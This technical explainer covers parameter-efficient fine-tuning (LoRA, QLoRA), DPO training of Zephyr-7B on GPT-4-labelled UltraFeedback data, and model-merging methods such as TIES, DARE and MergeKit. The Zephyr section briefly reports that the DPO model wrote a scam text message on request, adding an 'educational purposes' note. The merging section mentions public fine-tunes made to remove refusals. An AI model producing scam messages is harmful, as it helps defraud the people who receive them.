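Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry, and for each one the optimizer also stores a running average of the gradient and of its square. Low-rank adaptation, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $a$, the layer then computes

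$$h = W_0\,a + BA\,a$$

Most implementations also multiply the second term by a constant. The developer chooses the rank, $r$. If $W_0$ turns $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $n_{\text{out}}$ numbers, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, so the adapter has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ weights.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter trains $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$, or 0.8% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory requirement as three stored numbers per trained weight. By that measure, this matrix requires about 0.4 million numbers with the adapter and about 50 million without it.

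The product $BA$ is as large as the original matrix, but it can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. LoRA therefore works well only if fine-tuning needs few directions. On GPT-3, it matched or beat full fine-tuning while training 10,000 times fewer weights. Memory use fell by only a factor of three, because the frozen weights still have to be in memory.

### Four-bit base models

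*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues), published in May 2023, the same month as the DPO paper, shrank the frozen weights as well. It splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, so each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16. The levels lie closest together near zero, where most weights are. Each block also needs its own scaling constant, which would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses the constants too, reducing this to about an eighth of a bit.

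During training, the program converts the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers for each calculation. Gradients pass through these weights to the adapter, which is the only part that changes. Fine-tuning LLaMA 65B this way took less than 48 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of more than 780. A 33-billion-parameter model trained in under 12 hours on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

The compression seemed to reduce quality very little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models with 4-bit weights averaged 53.1%, compared with 53.0% for models with 16-bit weights and the same kind of adapter. Adapters had to be on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning, but their rank hardly mattered. However, Dettmers and colleagues could compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and all their training was supervised. When a dataset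 ranked several replies, they trained only on the best one.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

The 780 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B come to 12 bytes per weight, which would be 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 18 bytes per weight, the budget behind the earlier estimate for PPO, it would be 126 gigabytes. For adapters, *FinLoRA* (2024) lists memory use for Llama 3 8B at rank 8 with four examples per batch:

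| Method | Model size | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 12 bytes per weight | 7 billion | 84 |
| Adapter, 16-bit base | 8 billion | 30.9 |
| Adapter, 8-bit base | 8 billion | 11.4 |
| Adapter, 4-bit base | 8 billion | 8.3 |

Memory use fell by more than the 8 gigabytes saved on weights when going from 16 to 8 bits, so those two runs probably differed in other settings. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives about 12 gigabytes for LLaMA 7B with a 4-bit base. Either figure fits on a consumer card. The base model and the working data for each batch take up nearly all of the remaining memory. Dettmers and colleagues measured about 5 gigabytes for a 4-bit LLaMA 7B and 26 megabytes for its adapter, which is small enough to send by email.

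### One model in two roles

DPO needs probabilities from both the policy and the frozen reference model, which would normally mean keeping two models in memory. With an adapter, the two differ only by the term $BA$. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function temporarily switches the adapter off, so the same network can serve as the policy with the adapter on and as the reference model with it off. One of the two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so the policy and the reference model are identical when training begins, as DPO requires.

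This saves about 5 gigabytes for a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters and 14 gigabytes for a 16-bit one. People who train all the weights can save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, as Lambert recommends, then unloading that model before training.

According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide, the adapter method uses the wrong reference model if the supervised stage also used an adapter, because switching that adapter off brings back the base model from before supervised fine-tuning. The developer can merge the supervised adapter into the weights and add a new one on top. But merging works best on uncompressed weights, so the developer must then compress the model again or accept higher memory use. Alternatively, the developer can load the supervised adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the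 reference. This takes only one adapter's worth of extra memory.

### How UltraFeedback was built

Hobbyists could now afford the training but still lacked suitable preference pairs. Many existing datasets covered a single task, such as summarization. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human judges.

They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including conversations from ShareGPT and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to Llama 2, Vicuna, Alpaca and the much weaker Pythia. It included several sizes of the same model, so that the answers given to GPT-4 would show one writing style at different levels of quality. To make the answers more varied, they gave each model an extra instruction, such as to be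 truthful or helpful.

GPT-4 then scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each quality, it was given a written description of each score and all four answers together, and it gave reasons for its scores. It also wrote a critique of each answer in response to a separate prompt. This produced more than a million scores and comments on about 256,000 answers.

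DPO needs pairs, so the Zephyr team reduced each set of four answers to two. The answer with the highest average score became the chosen answer, and the team picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

This reduction discards much of the information in the scores. A win by 4.75 to 4.5 counts the same as a win by 4.75 to 1.5, although the closer comparison could easily have gone the other way. Averaging also gives the four qualities equal weight, so an answer with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3 beats one with 4, 4, 4 and 5, even if the user cared most about the last quality.

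### What the labels measure

Each label in UltraFeedback records which answer GPT-4 rated higher under instructions written by a group of researchers, mostly in China. None of the preferences came from users of the finished chatbot. OpenAI's training had shaped GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 scored its own answers as well as those of 16 other models.

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, to see how often people agreed with GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the same verdict as an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing randomly among a win, a tie and a loss. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict in 68.6% of cases.

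This is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for a single student judge, but it does not show that the labels are correct. In mathematics, logic and programming, GPT-4 recorded more losses for the group's own model than the students did. An expert who worked out the right answers got results closer to the students' verdicts. Cui and colleagues also warn that AI judges can favour long answers, certain styles and answers in certain positions. A model trained on the labels can learn these biases along with better judgement.

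AI-labelled data also improved open chat models through reinforcement learning, without DPO, though DPO let more people use the data. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public data, then ran PPO on a 13-billion-parameter chat model based on LLaMA. As judged by GPT-4, the model's average win rate on three chat tests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but it gained only about one point on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

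### Zephyr-7B

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model that the French company Mistral AI had just released. Mistral 7B matched models several times its size on many tests.

The supervised stage used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by ChatGPT. A model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out unhelpful replies and trained on the remaining conversations, about 200,000, for one pass through the data.

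Tunstall and colleagues then ran DPO for three epochs on the UltraFeedback pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. That was similar in scale to the 24 processor-hours of Alpaca's supervised run, but 16 A100s were still far more than a hobbyist would own. They trained all the weights and did not try LoRA, though they expected it to give similar results.

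Zephyr's main result came from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10, a method with known biases. Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat-70B, a Meta model ten times as large and trained through RLHF with a great deal of human feedback. But Llama-2-Chat-70B remained slightly ahead on AlpacaEval (92.7% to 90.6%) and well ahead on MMLU (69.8% to 61.4%). Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding.

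Zephyr's result is partly due to its base model, Mistral 7B. Mistral AI's own chat version of that model, which Tunstall and colleagues list as trained only with supervised fine-tuning, scored 6.84, almost the same as Llama-2-Chat-70B. So a small model had caught up with Meta's 70B model on this test before anyone applied DPO to it.

### What DPO added

Tunstall and colleagues separated the effects of the stages by training Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage:

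| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Supervised on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Supervised on UltraChat, then supervised on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Supervised on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval, though the AlpacaEval gain was smaller than the margin of error. Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered its scores on both tests, so the MT-Bench gain came from the contrast between good and bad answers, not just from seeing more good ones. Without a supervised stage, DPO failed, and the model did not even learn the format of a conversation.

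The three-epoch version improved more, scoring 0.70 points higher than the supervised model on MT-Bench and 4.9 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval. The team compared several combinations of epochs on MT-Bench and released the best, so a little of that gain may be luck. GPT-4 also labelled the training data and scored the tests, which favours a model trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Tunstall and colleagues aimed only to make Zephyr helpful and did not consider safety. UltraFeedback's creators had not deliberately included any safety conversations either. When the Zephyr team asked for a scam text message, the DPO version wrote one and added a note that it was for educational purposes.

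### Why it took until October

Practitioners had known about DPO for months. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, had explained it in *RLHF and alternatives* on 30 August 2023. But they still lacked suitable data and the right learning rate. UltraFeedback, with its large and varied set of pairs, came out only in October.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for supervised training and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, which is 40 times lower. Someone who reused the supervised setting for DPO would probably have damaged the model and might have blamed the method. DPO may need the lower rate because its loss keeps falling as the margin between the answers grows, so large steps quickly move the model far from the reference.

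Adapters need higher learning rates than full fine-tuning because they start with no effect on the model and have few weights. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, an adapter version of Zephyr, used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the rate of the full run. Its model card also shows likelihood displacement. On held-out pairs, the average implicit reward was −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones. The model ranked 74% of pairs correctly, but training had made both kinds of answer less likely on average.

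### Code and tutorials

Hugging Face released the training scripts as *The Alignment Handbook*. Its *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* cover a full version and a QLoRA version, each with one command for the supervised stage and one for DPO. The full version needs eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the QLoRA version runs on one. By May 2025, 5,172 GitHub users had bookmarked the handbook and 442 had made their own copy, according to Ecosyste.ms.

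Publishing everything also let others find mistakes. Argilla found that a few thousand UltraFeedback labels were wrong, and a bug in Hugging Face's software had been ending supervised training early. After fixing both, the handbook's developers matched Zephyr with one epoch of DPO instead of three and a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with the same data and supervised model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of the test, from 14.0 to 16.3, but lowering it further to 0.005 reduced the score to 12.4. A second model, Tülu 2, did best at 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005. The best setting therefore depended on the model, and people who copied Zephyr's numbers got a recipe that worked but was not the best.

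Tutorials reduced the requirements further. Labonne (2024), in *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization*, improved a popular hobbyist model called OpenHermes by training a rank-16 adapter on a 4-bit base for about an hour on one A100. Its average score on Hugging Face's public leaderboard rose by 6.7 points, with the largest gain in grade-school mathematics.

Labonne used data from Intel that was labelled without a judge. Answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4 counted as chosen and answers from Llama 2 13B as rejected, on the assumption that the stronger model had written the better answer. In the example Labonne prints, the chosen answer is one plain sentence, and the rejected one opens with "Sure!" and an introduction. The training loss fell almost to zero within 50 steps, or about 800 pairs. Labonne suspected that the difference between the answers might be too obvious, and a model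 can rank such pairs correctly just by recognizing the source of each answer.

Other guides followed within weeks, including *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024), which was written for a single processor. *Scripts for fine-tuning Llama 2 using the Hugging Face TRL library*, a hobbyist's collection, ran DPO on models with up to 13 billion parameters on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. PyTorch later included a ready-made recipe for Llama 3.1 8B that uses one processor with an adapter and four without one.

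Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) found in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* that a cheap run can still fail. They trained a Mistral-based model with QLoRA for 13 hours on two workstation cards, using 11,000 pairs from Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback. They describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them. The loss, which starts at 0.69 in standard DPO, spiked to 33.7 partway through. The trained model's answers to factual questions shared fewer words with the reference answers than the original model's did, and the team saw no clear improvement when they read them. Their learning rate was at least five times what Hugging Face now suggests for adapters, which may explain the instability.

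### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO also became part of large training recipes. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Reinforcement learning tends to score slightly higher, but developers keep using DPO and its variants because these methods let them test new data quickly.

The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide still opens with an example that uses UltraFeedback to train a small Qwen model in a few lines of code. The trainer now offers more than a dozen loss functions and supports models that process images or call other software.

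Labelling may become cheaper too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a fraction of a human-labelled dataset, had it label the rest, and gave more weight to the pairs it labelled confidently. With 30% of the human labels, this method outperformed DPO with all of them. The evidence comes from single runs judged by a reward model. If the result holds, a hobbyist could label data without paying for a commercial model, and the labels would reflect the preferences of the people who judged the first pairs.

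Reinforcement learning has become more common again because of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, so they need no reward model. They can also combine reinforcement learning with DPO, as in Tülu 3, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lambert expects the investment in reasoning models to bring reinforcement learning back into preference tuning as well.

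Individuals can use checkable tasks with DPO too. *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO and synthetic data*, a tutorial on philschmid, has a model write four solutions to each of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dropping the problems that yield no usable pair leaves about 1,900 pairs. The model generates its answers once, before training, so the data matches the model when training starts, without the extra compute of an online loop.

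Full reinforcement learning is also possible on small equipment. *peft integration*, a guide to using adapters with Hugging Face's training library, includes a command for running GRPO with a rank-32 adapter on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adapter saves memory but does not reduce the work of generating answers. Eight 1,000-token attempts at each of 10,000 problems come to 80 million tokens, and the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs processes 20,000 finished answers and can process all the tokens of an answer at once.

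Individuals can therefore use the newer method, but it costs more than DPO. Li's results at half a billion parameters suggest that it also helps least on the smallest models, which are the easiest to afford.

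## Model merging: combining fine-tuned models without training

Model merging combines the weights of two or more finished models with a formula and saves the result as a new model. Unlike a DPO run with an adapter, it needs no graphics card or preference pairs. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were already merging models, and for some time its most popular versions were merges by enthusiasts, as Akiba, Shing and colleagues recount in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). So merging did not depend on preference tuning, but DPO increased the supply of fine-tunes that share a base model, which are the ones that merge well.

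### Why a shared base model matters

The simplest merge averages each pair of corresponding weights. This works only if the averaged weights also make a good model. Researchers picture a network's possible weights as a landscape in which height is the loss. The loss stays low between two models in the same valley, or basin, but a ridge may separate models in different valleys.

Fine-tunes of one base model usually end up in the same basin, a region of weight values where the loss stays low. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image models trained from the same pretrained weights ended up close together in one basin and made similar mistakes, while models trained from random starting points ended up in different basins. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights very little,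 usually by less than 0.002 each. *Model soups* (2022) shows that averaging several fine-tunes often gives a better model than the best single fine-tune, with no extra computation when the model runs.

Merging unrelated models fails for a different reason, because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Suppose two tiny networks each subtract a second number from a first. In network A, unit 1 holds the first number and unit 2 the second, and the output weights are +1 and −1. Network B has the two units swapped, so its output weights are −1 and +1. Both networks are always right, but averaging their weights gives output weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs 0.

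In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match another before averaging their weights. For some image classifiers this removed the ridge of high loss between the two networks, though they also found a case where reordering could not remove it. Such methods have not become common for language models. Models with different architectures are even harder to merge because their weights do not correspond at all.

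Merging is likely, but not certain, to work when the models share a base model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) concludes that fine-tunes of the same pretrained language model may settle in different basins from a small set.

### Task vectors

Most merging methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector:

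$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

It has one number for every weight in the model. Task Arithmetic takes a base model and several of its fine-tunes, adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and adds it to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

With $\lambda = 1/n$, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more of each change.

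Subtracting a task vector weakens the behaviour that the fine-tuning trained in. Ilharco's team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

Adding task vectors together combined the skills of the fine-tuned models. Across eight image classification tasks, models merged from two specialists kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and a model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the changes for one task hardly overlapped with those for another. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are approximately the sum of the features from each vector alone.

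Public models gave a much smaller benefit. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible fine-tunes of the language model T5 on the Hugging Face Hub and tried adding each one's task vector to their own models for four tasks. Even after they used held-out data to pick the best addition for each task, the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Spherical interpolation

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) takes two models and a mixing fraction $t$. It treats each set of weights as an arrow and moves along the arc from one arrow to the other instead of the straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them,

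$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_B$$

The purpose is to preserve length. The average of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 has length only 0.71, while the arrow halfway along the arc between them still has length 1.

Averaging and spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) give nearly the same result for fine-tunes of the same base model, because the models' weights point in almost the same direction. At an angle of 2 degrees, averaging shortens the weight vector by less than 0.02%. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) merged two of their DPO models both ways. The mean score over six benchmarks was 74.00 with averaging and 73.96 with SLERP.

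### TIES, worked by hand

Averaging can cancel changes that matter. If one model changed a weight a lot and another hardly touched it, the average halves the important change. If two models moved a weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed for these two problems, has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
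2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.

The program then multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the base model. The following example uses three weights from two models, with changes in thousandths. Trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model.

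| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | A after trimming | B after trimming | Elected sign | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.8 | 0 | + | +0.8 | +0.45 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | + | +0.6 | +0.20 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | − | −0.4 | −0.25 |

For weight 1, trimming removes B's small change, so TIES keeps A's change in full. For weight 2, the changes sum to +0.4, so the elected sign is positive and TIES drops B's negative change. If weight 2 was 0.0200 in the base model, it becomes 0.0206 with TIES at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.0202 with averaging. For weight 3, only B's change remains.

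TIES moves all three weights further from their base values than averaging does. This helps if the large changes produce the skills, but hurts if they are mostly noise.

Yadav and colleagues had reason to expect the former, since keeping only the largest 20% of changes in a single model barely affected its performance. With T5-large, their merged model scored 76.9, compared with 73.3 for Task Arithmetic and 59.6 for plain averaging. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks, so the merged model was still much weaker than they were.

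### DARE

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", also thins out task vectors, but at random. It sets a fraction $p$ of the changes to zero and divides the others by $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.9, one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. A layer's output adds up the effects of many weights, so on average the total stays the same. Task Arithmetic or TIES then combines the thinned vectors, which are less likely to change the same weights.

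Yu and colleagues at Alibaba reported that they could drop 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights, or even 99% in some large models, with little loss in performance. They also reported that, without using a graphics card, they had produced merged models that outperformed the originals. They combined three models based on Llama 2 13B: WizardLM for instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and a coding model. On the chat test AlpacaEval, the three-way merge scored 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for WizardLM.

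DARE contributed little to these gains. Task Arithmetic without it scored 69.0% on the same test. On grade-school mathematics, a merge of WizardLM and WizardMath scored 66.3% with or without DARE, up from 64.2% for WizardMath. The largest reported gain, 19.6%, was for a two-model merge in programming, measured against its coding parent, a weak model. The merge scored 33.0%, below the 34.0% of its other parent, WizardLM. DARE did fix some TIES merges that failed without it.

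The method also depends on knowing which model a fine-tuned model was built from. The programming model WizardCoder was built from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. WizardCoder's weights differ far more from Llama 2's than from Code Llama's. Dropping just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 reduced WizardCoder's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

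### Stacking layers

Layer stacking, which hobbyists call frankenmerging, arranges blocks of layers from one or more models in a new order without changing their weights. The result is usually larger than its parents, so it needs more memory and runs more slowly. Goliath-120b, a popular hobbyist model, was made this way.

Kim and colleagues at the Korean company Upstage built a 48-layer model with 10.7 billion parameters from two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. They stacked layers 1 to 24 from one copy and layers 9 to 32 from the other. A hobbyist had independently built a model with the same arrangement.

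Each layer has learned to work with the output of the layer before it, so joining layers that weren't trained together disrupts the model. Upstage's stacked model was worse than Mistral 7B until the company pretrained it further. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes the same pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model. Its developers duplicated layers from the middle, found that the enlarged model did worse, and then trained it on 100 billion tokens. In both cases, stacking produced a larger model with little compute, but that model needed further training to perform well.

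### MergeKit and the cost of a merge

MergeKit, an open-source program by Charles Goddard and colleagues at the company Arcee, made all of these methods available without programming. The user writes a short configuration file such as this one:

```yaml
merge_method: ties
base_model: mistral-7b
models:
  - model: chat-fine-tune
    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.5}
  - model: mathematics-fine-tune
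    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.5}
dtype: bfloat16
```

Density is the share of changes that survive trimming, and weight is each model's share in the mix. The program matches the models' blocks of weights by name and applies the chosen formula. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program loads only the blocks it needs for each step, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no graphics card. Anyone can copy a configuration file, change one line and make another model. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the output contains only weights, without the optimizer data needed to resume an interrupted training run.

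Merging two 7-billion-parameter models requires reading about 28 gigabytes and writing 14, which takes about a minute and a half at 500 megabytes per second, far less time than testing the result. A weighted average takes roughly three operations per weight, or 21 billion in total. A model of this size needs about 14 billion operations to generate a single token, so merging takes about as much computation as generating one or two tokens. By comparison, Labonne's DPO run with an adapter took an hour on an A100, and Zephyr's full run took 32 to 64 processor-hours.

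Goddard and colleagues also tested four merging methods on Llama 2 7B Chat and Meditron 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with extra pretraining on medical texts. Averaging and SLERP both produced models that beat the two parent models on all six benchmarks, three medical and three general. On MMLU, the averaged model scored 48.4%, against 46.4% and 33.1% for the parents. DARE combined with TIES produced the worst merge on every benchmark. Meditron's long extra training is a likely reason for this result, since Yu and colleagues had warned that DARE fails when the changes from the base model are large.

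### Searching for a recipe

People largely chose settings such as weight and density by trial and error. At Sakana AI in Tokyo, Akiba and colleagues automated the search with an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a batch of settings, scores the resulting models and shifts the next batch towards the settings that scored better. They merged a Japanese chat model with two English mathematics models, all derived from Mistral 7B. The search adjusted two settings per model.

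The test was 250 mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so the parent models could fail for different reasons.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese chat model | 9.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Abel, the other mathematics model | 30.0 |
| TIES merge, untuned | 4.4 |
| DARE–TIES merge, untuned | 35.2 |
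| DARE–TIES merge after the search | 52.0 |
| Best result from fine-tuning a parent | 43.2 |

This was a large gain, and the search used different problems from the test. The untuned merges show that the choice of settings mattered more than merging itself. One untuned merge, a layer stack of two of the same parents, got no answers right.

The search took much more computation than an ordinary merge. It built 1,000 models and tested each on 1,069 problems, generating more than a million answers. It also needed problems very similar to those in the final test. The merged model did better than one fine-tuned on the same 1,069 problems, and it kept its general ability in Japanese. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025, and work on automated merging continues with methods such as *EvoGM* (2026).

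### A test on public models

Most of these results came from merging parent models that researchers had chosen for their different skills. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on the mixed collection of models on the Hub. The study used four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and twelve public fine-tunes of each. The fine-tunes ranged from medicine and finance to Italian, home automation and the removal of refusals.

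For each base model, the researchers drew 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes and merged each set using every method. They also merged all twelve fine-tunes, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The methods were Task Arithmetic, TIES and four newer ones. Model Stock moves from the base model towards the average of the fine-tunes, and moves less when their task vectors point in different directions. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting adjust the main directions of change within each layer, and Subspace Boosting is applied on top of another merging method.

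The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
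| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Only Task Arithmetic gave clear and dependable gains, generally of less than one point. Every Task Arithmetic merge of six or more models beat the base model. The individual fine-tunes scored 1.11 points below the base model on average, and only a quarter of them beat it, so the gains did not come from merging strong models.

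The best-performing method was also the simplest. Hitit and colleagues call it Task Arithmetic, but it was in effect a plain average, because MergeKit by default divides the combined task vector by the number of models. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each of them, so the merged model stays close to the base. Averaging shrinks changes found in only one fine-tune and preserves those that several share.

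TIES prevents much of this cancellation, as in the worked example. But when the fine-tunes were trained for unrelated purposes, the large changes it preserves may not contribute to a shared skill. The merged model's accuracy fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose, and the team had to use $\lambda = 0.1$, a tenth of the value recommended in the TIES paper. The team chose settings using the same benchmarks on which it reported results. This gave TIES an advantage, as it did the other methods, so its weak results are more convincing.

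The paper also reports that Task Arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models, but its tables do not support this well. A quarter of the Qwen3 4B fine-tunes scored above the base model's 55.3%, yet the supposed best one is listed at 54.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more models beat the best fine-tune, so downloading that fine-tune was the better choice for someone who wanted the highest score.

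The benchmarks did not measure conversation quality or most of the specialised skills people had made the fine-tunes for, so a merge could be useful in ways that these averages miss. But Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, found a similar ranking with more closely matched parents. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with its mathematics and coding versions. Most merges scored between their two parents, SLERP did best, and TIES and DARE–TIES did worst.

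### Why hobbyists reported larger gains

These small averages are compatible with reports of large improvements, because the reports usually describe chosen parents, chosen tests and chosen results.

Merging helps more when the parent models have different strengths. In Sakana's experiment, one parent was good at Japanese and the others at mathematics, and the test required both. Kim and colleagues at Upstage found the same on a smaller scale. They deliberately trained two DPO candidates with different strengths, which scored 73.73 and 73.28, and averaging their weights produced a model that scored 74.00. Two earlier DPO models had more similar strengths, scoring within 0.4 points of each other on four of the six benchmarks. Merging them produced a model that scored 73.21, below the better parent's 73.42.

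A merge can also raise the score on one benchmark while lowering the average, and a hobbyist who cares only about that benchmark would consider it a success. The largest gain in the study by Hitit and colleagues was 13% on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects, and it came from using Iso-C to merge all twelve Llama 3.2 3B fine-tunes. The same merge lowered the average over all 16 benchmarks by 2.48 points.

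Merging two models with Task Arithmetic barely changed the average score, yet 49% of those merges beat the base model. Someone who makes a dozen merges in an evening and uploads the best will therefore nearly always have an improvement to report, even if some of it is luck.

The gains at the top of the public ranking were often tiny. In January 2024, a DARE merge by Yu and colleagues ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models on Hugging Face's leaderboard with an average score of 75.49, compared with 75.29 for one of its parent models. Merges, including some published with DARE, could also inherit high scores from parent models that had been trained on test questions.

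### Merging in laboratories

Companies still merge models, mostly ones they trained themselves. According to Hitit and colleagues, in the case of Cohere's Command A, a 2025 language model for businesses, the merged model kept much of the specialist models' ability but did not surpass them. They also cite IBM's 2025 Granite embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers for searching. IBM merged models with different training objectives into a teacher, then trained another model to imitate it.

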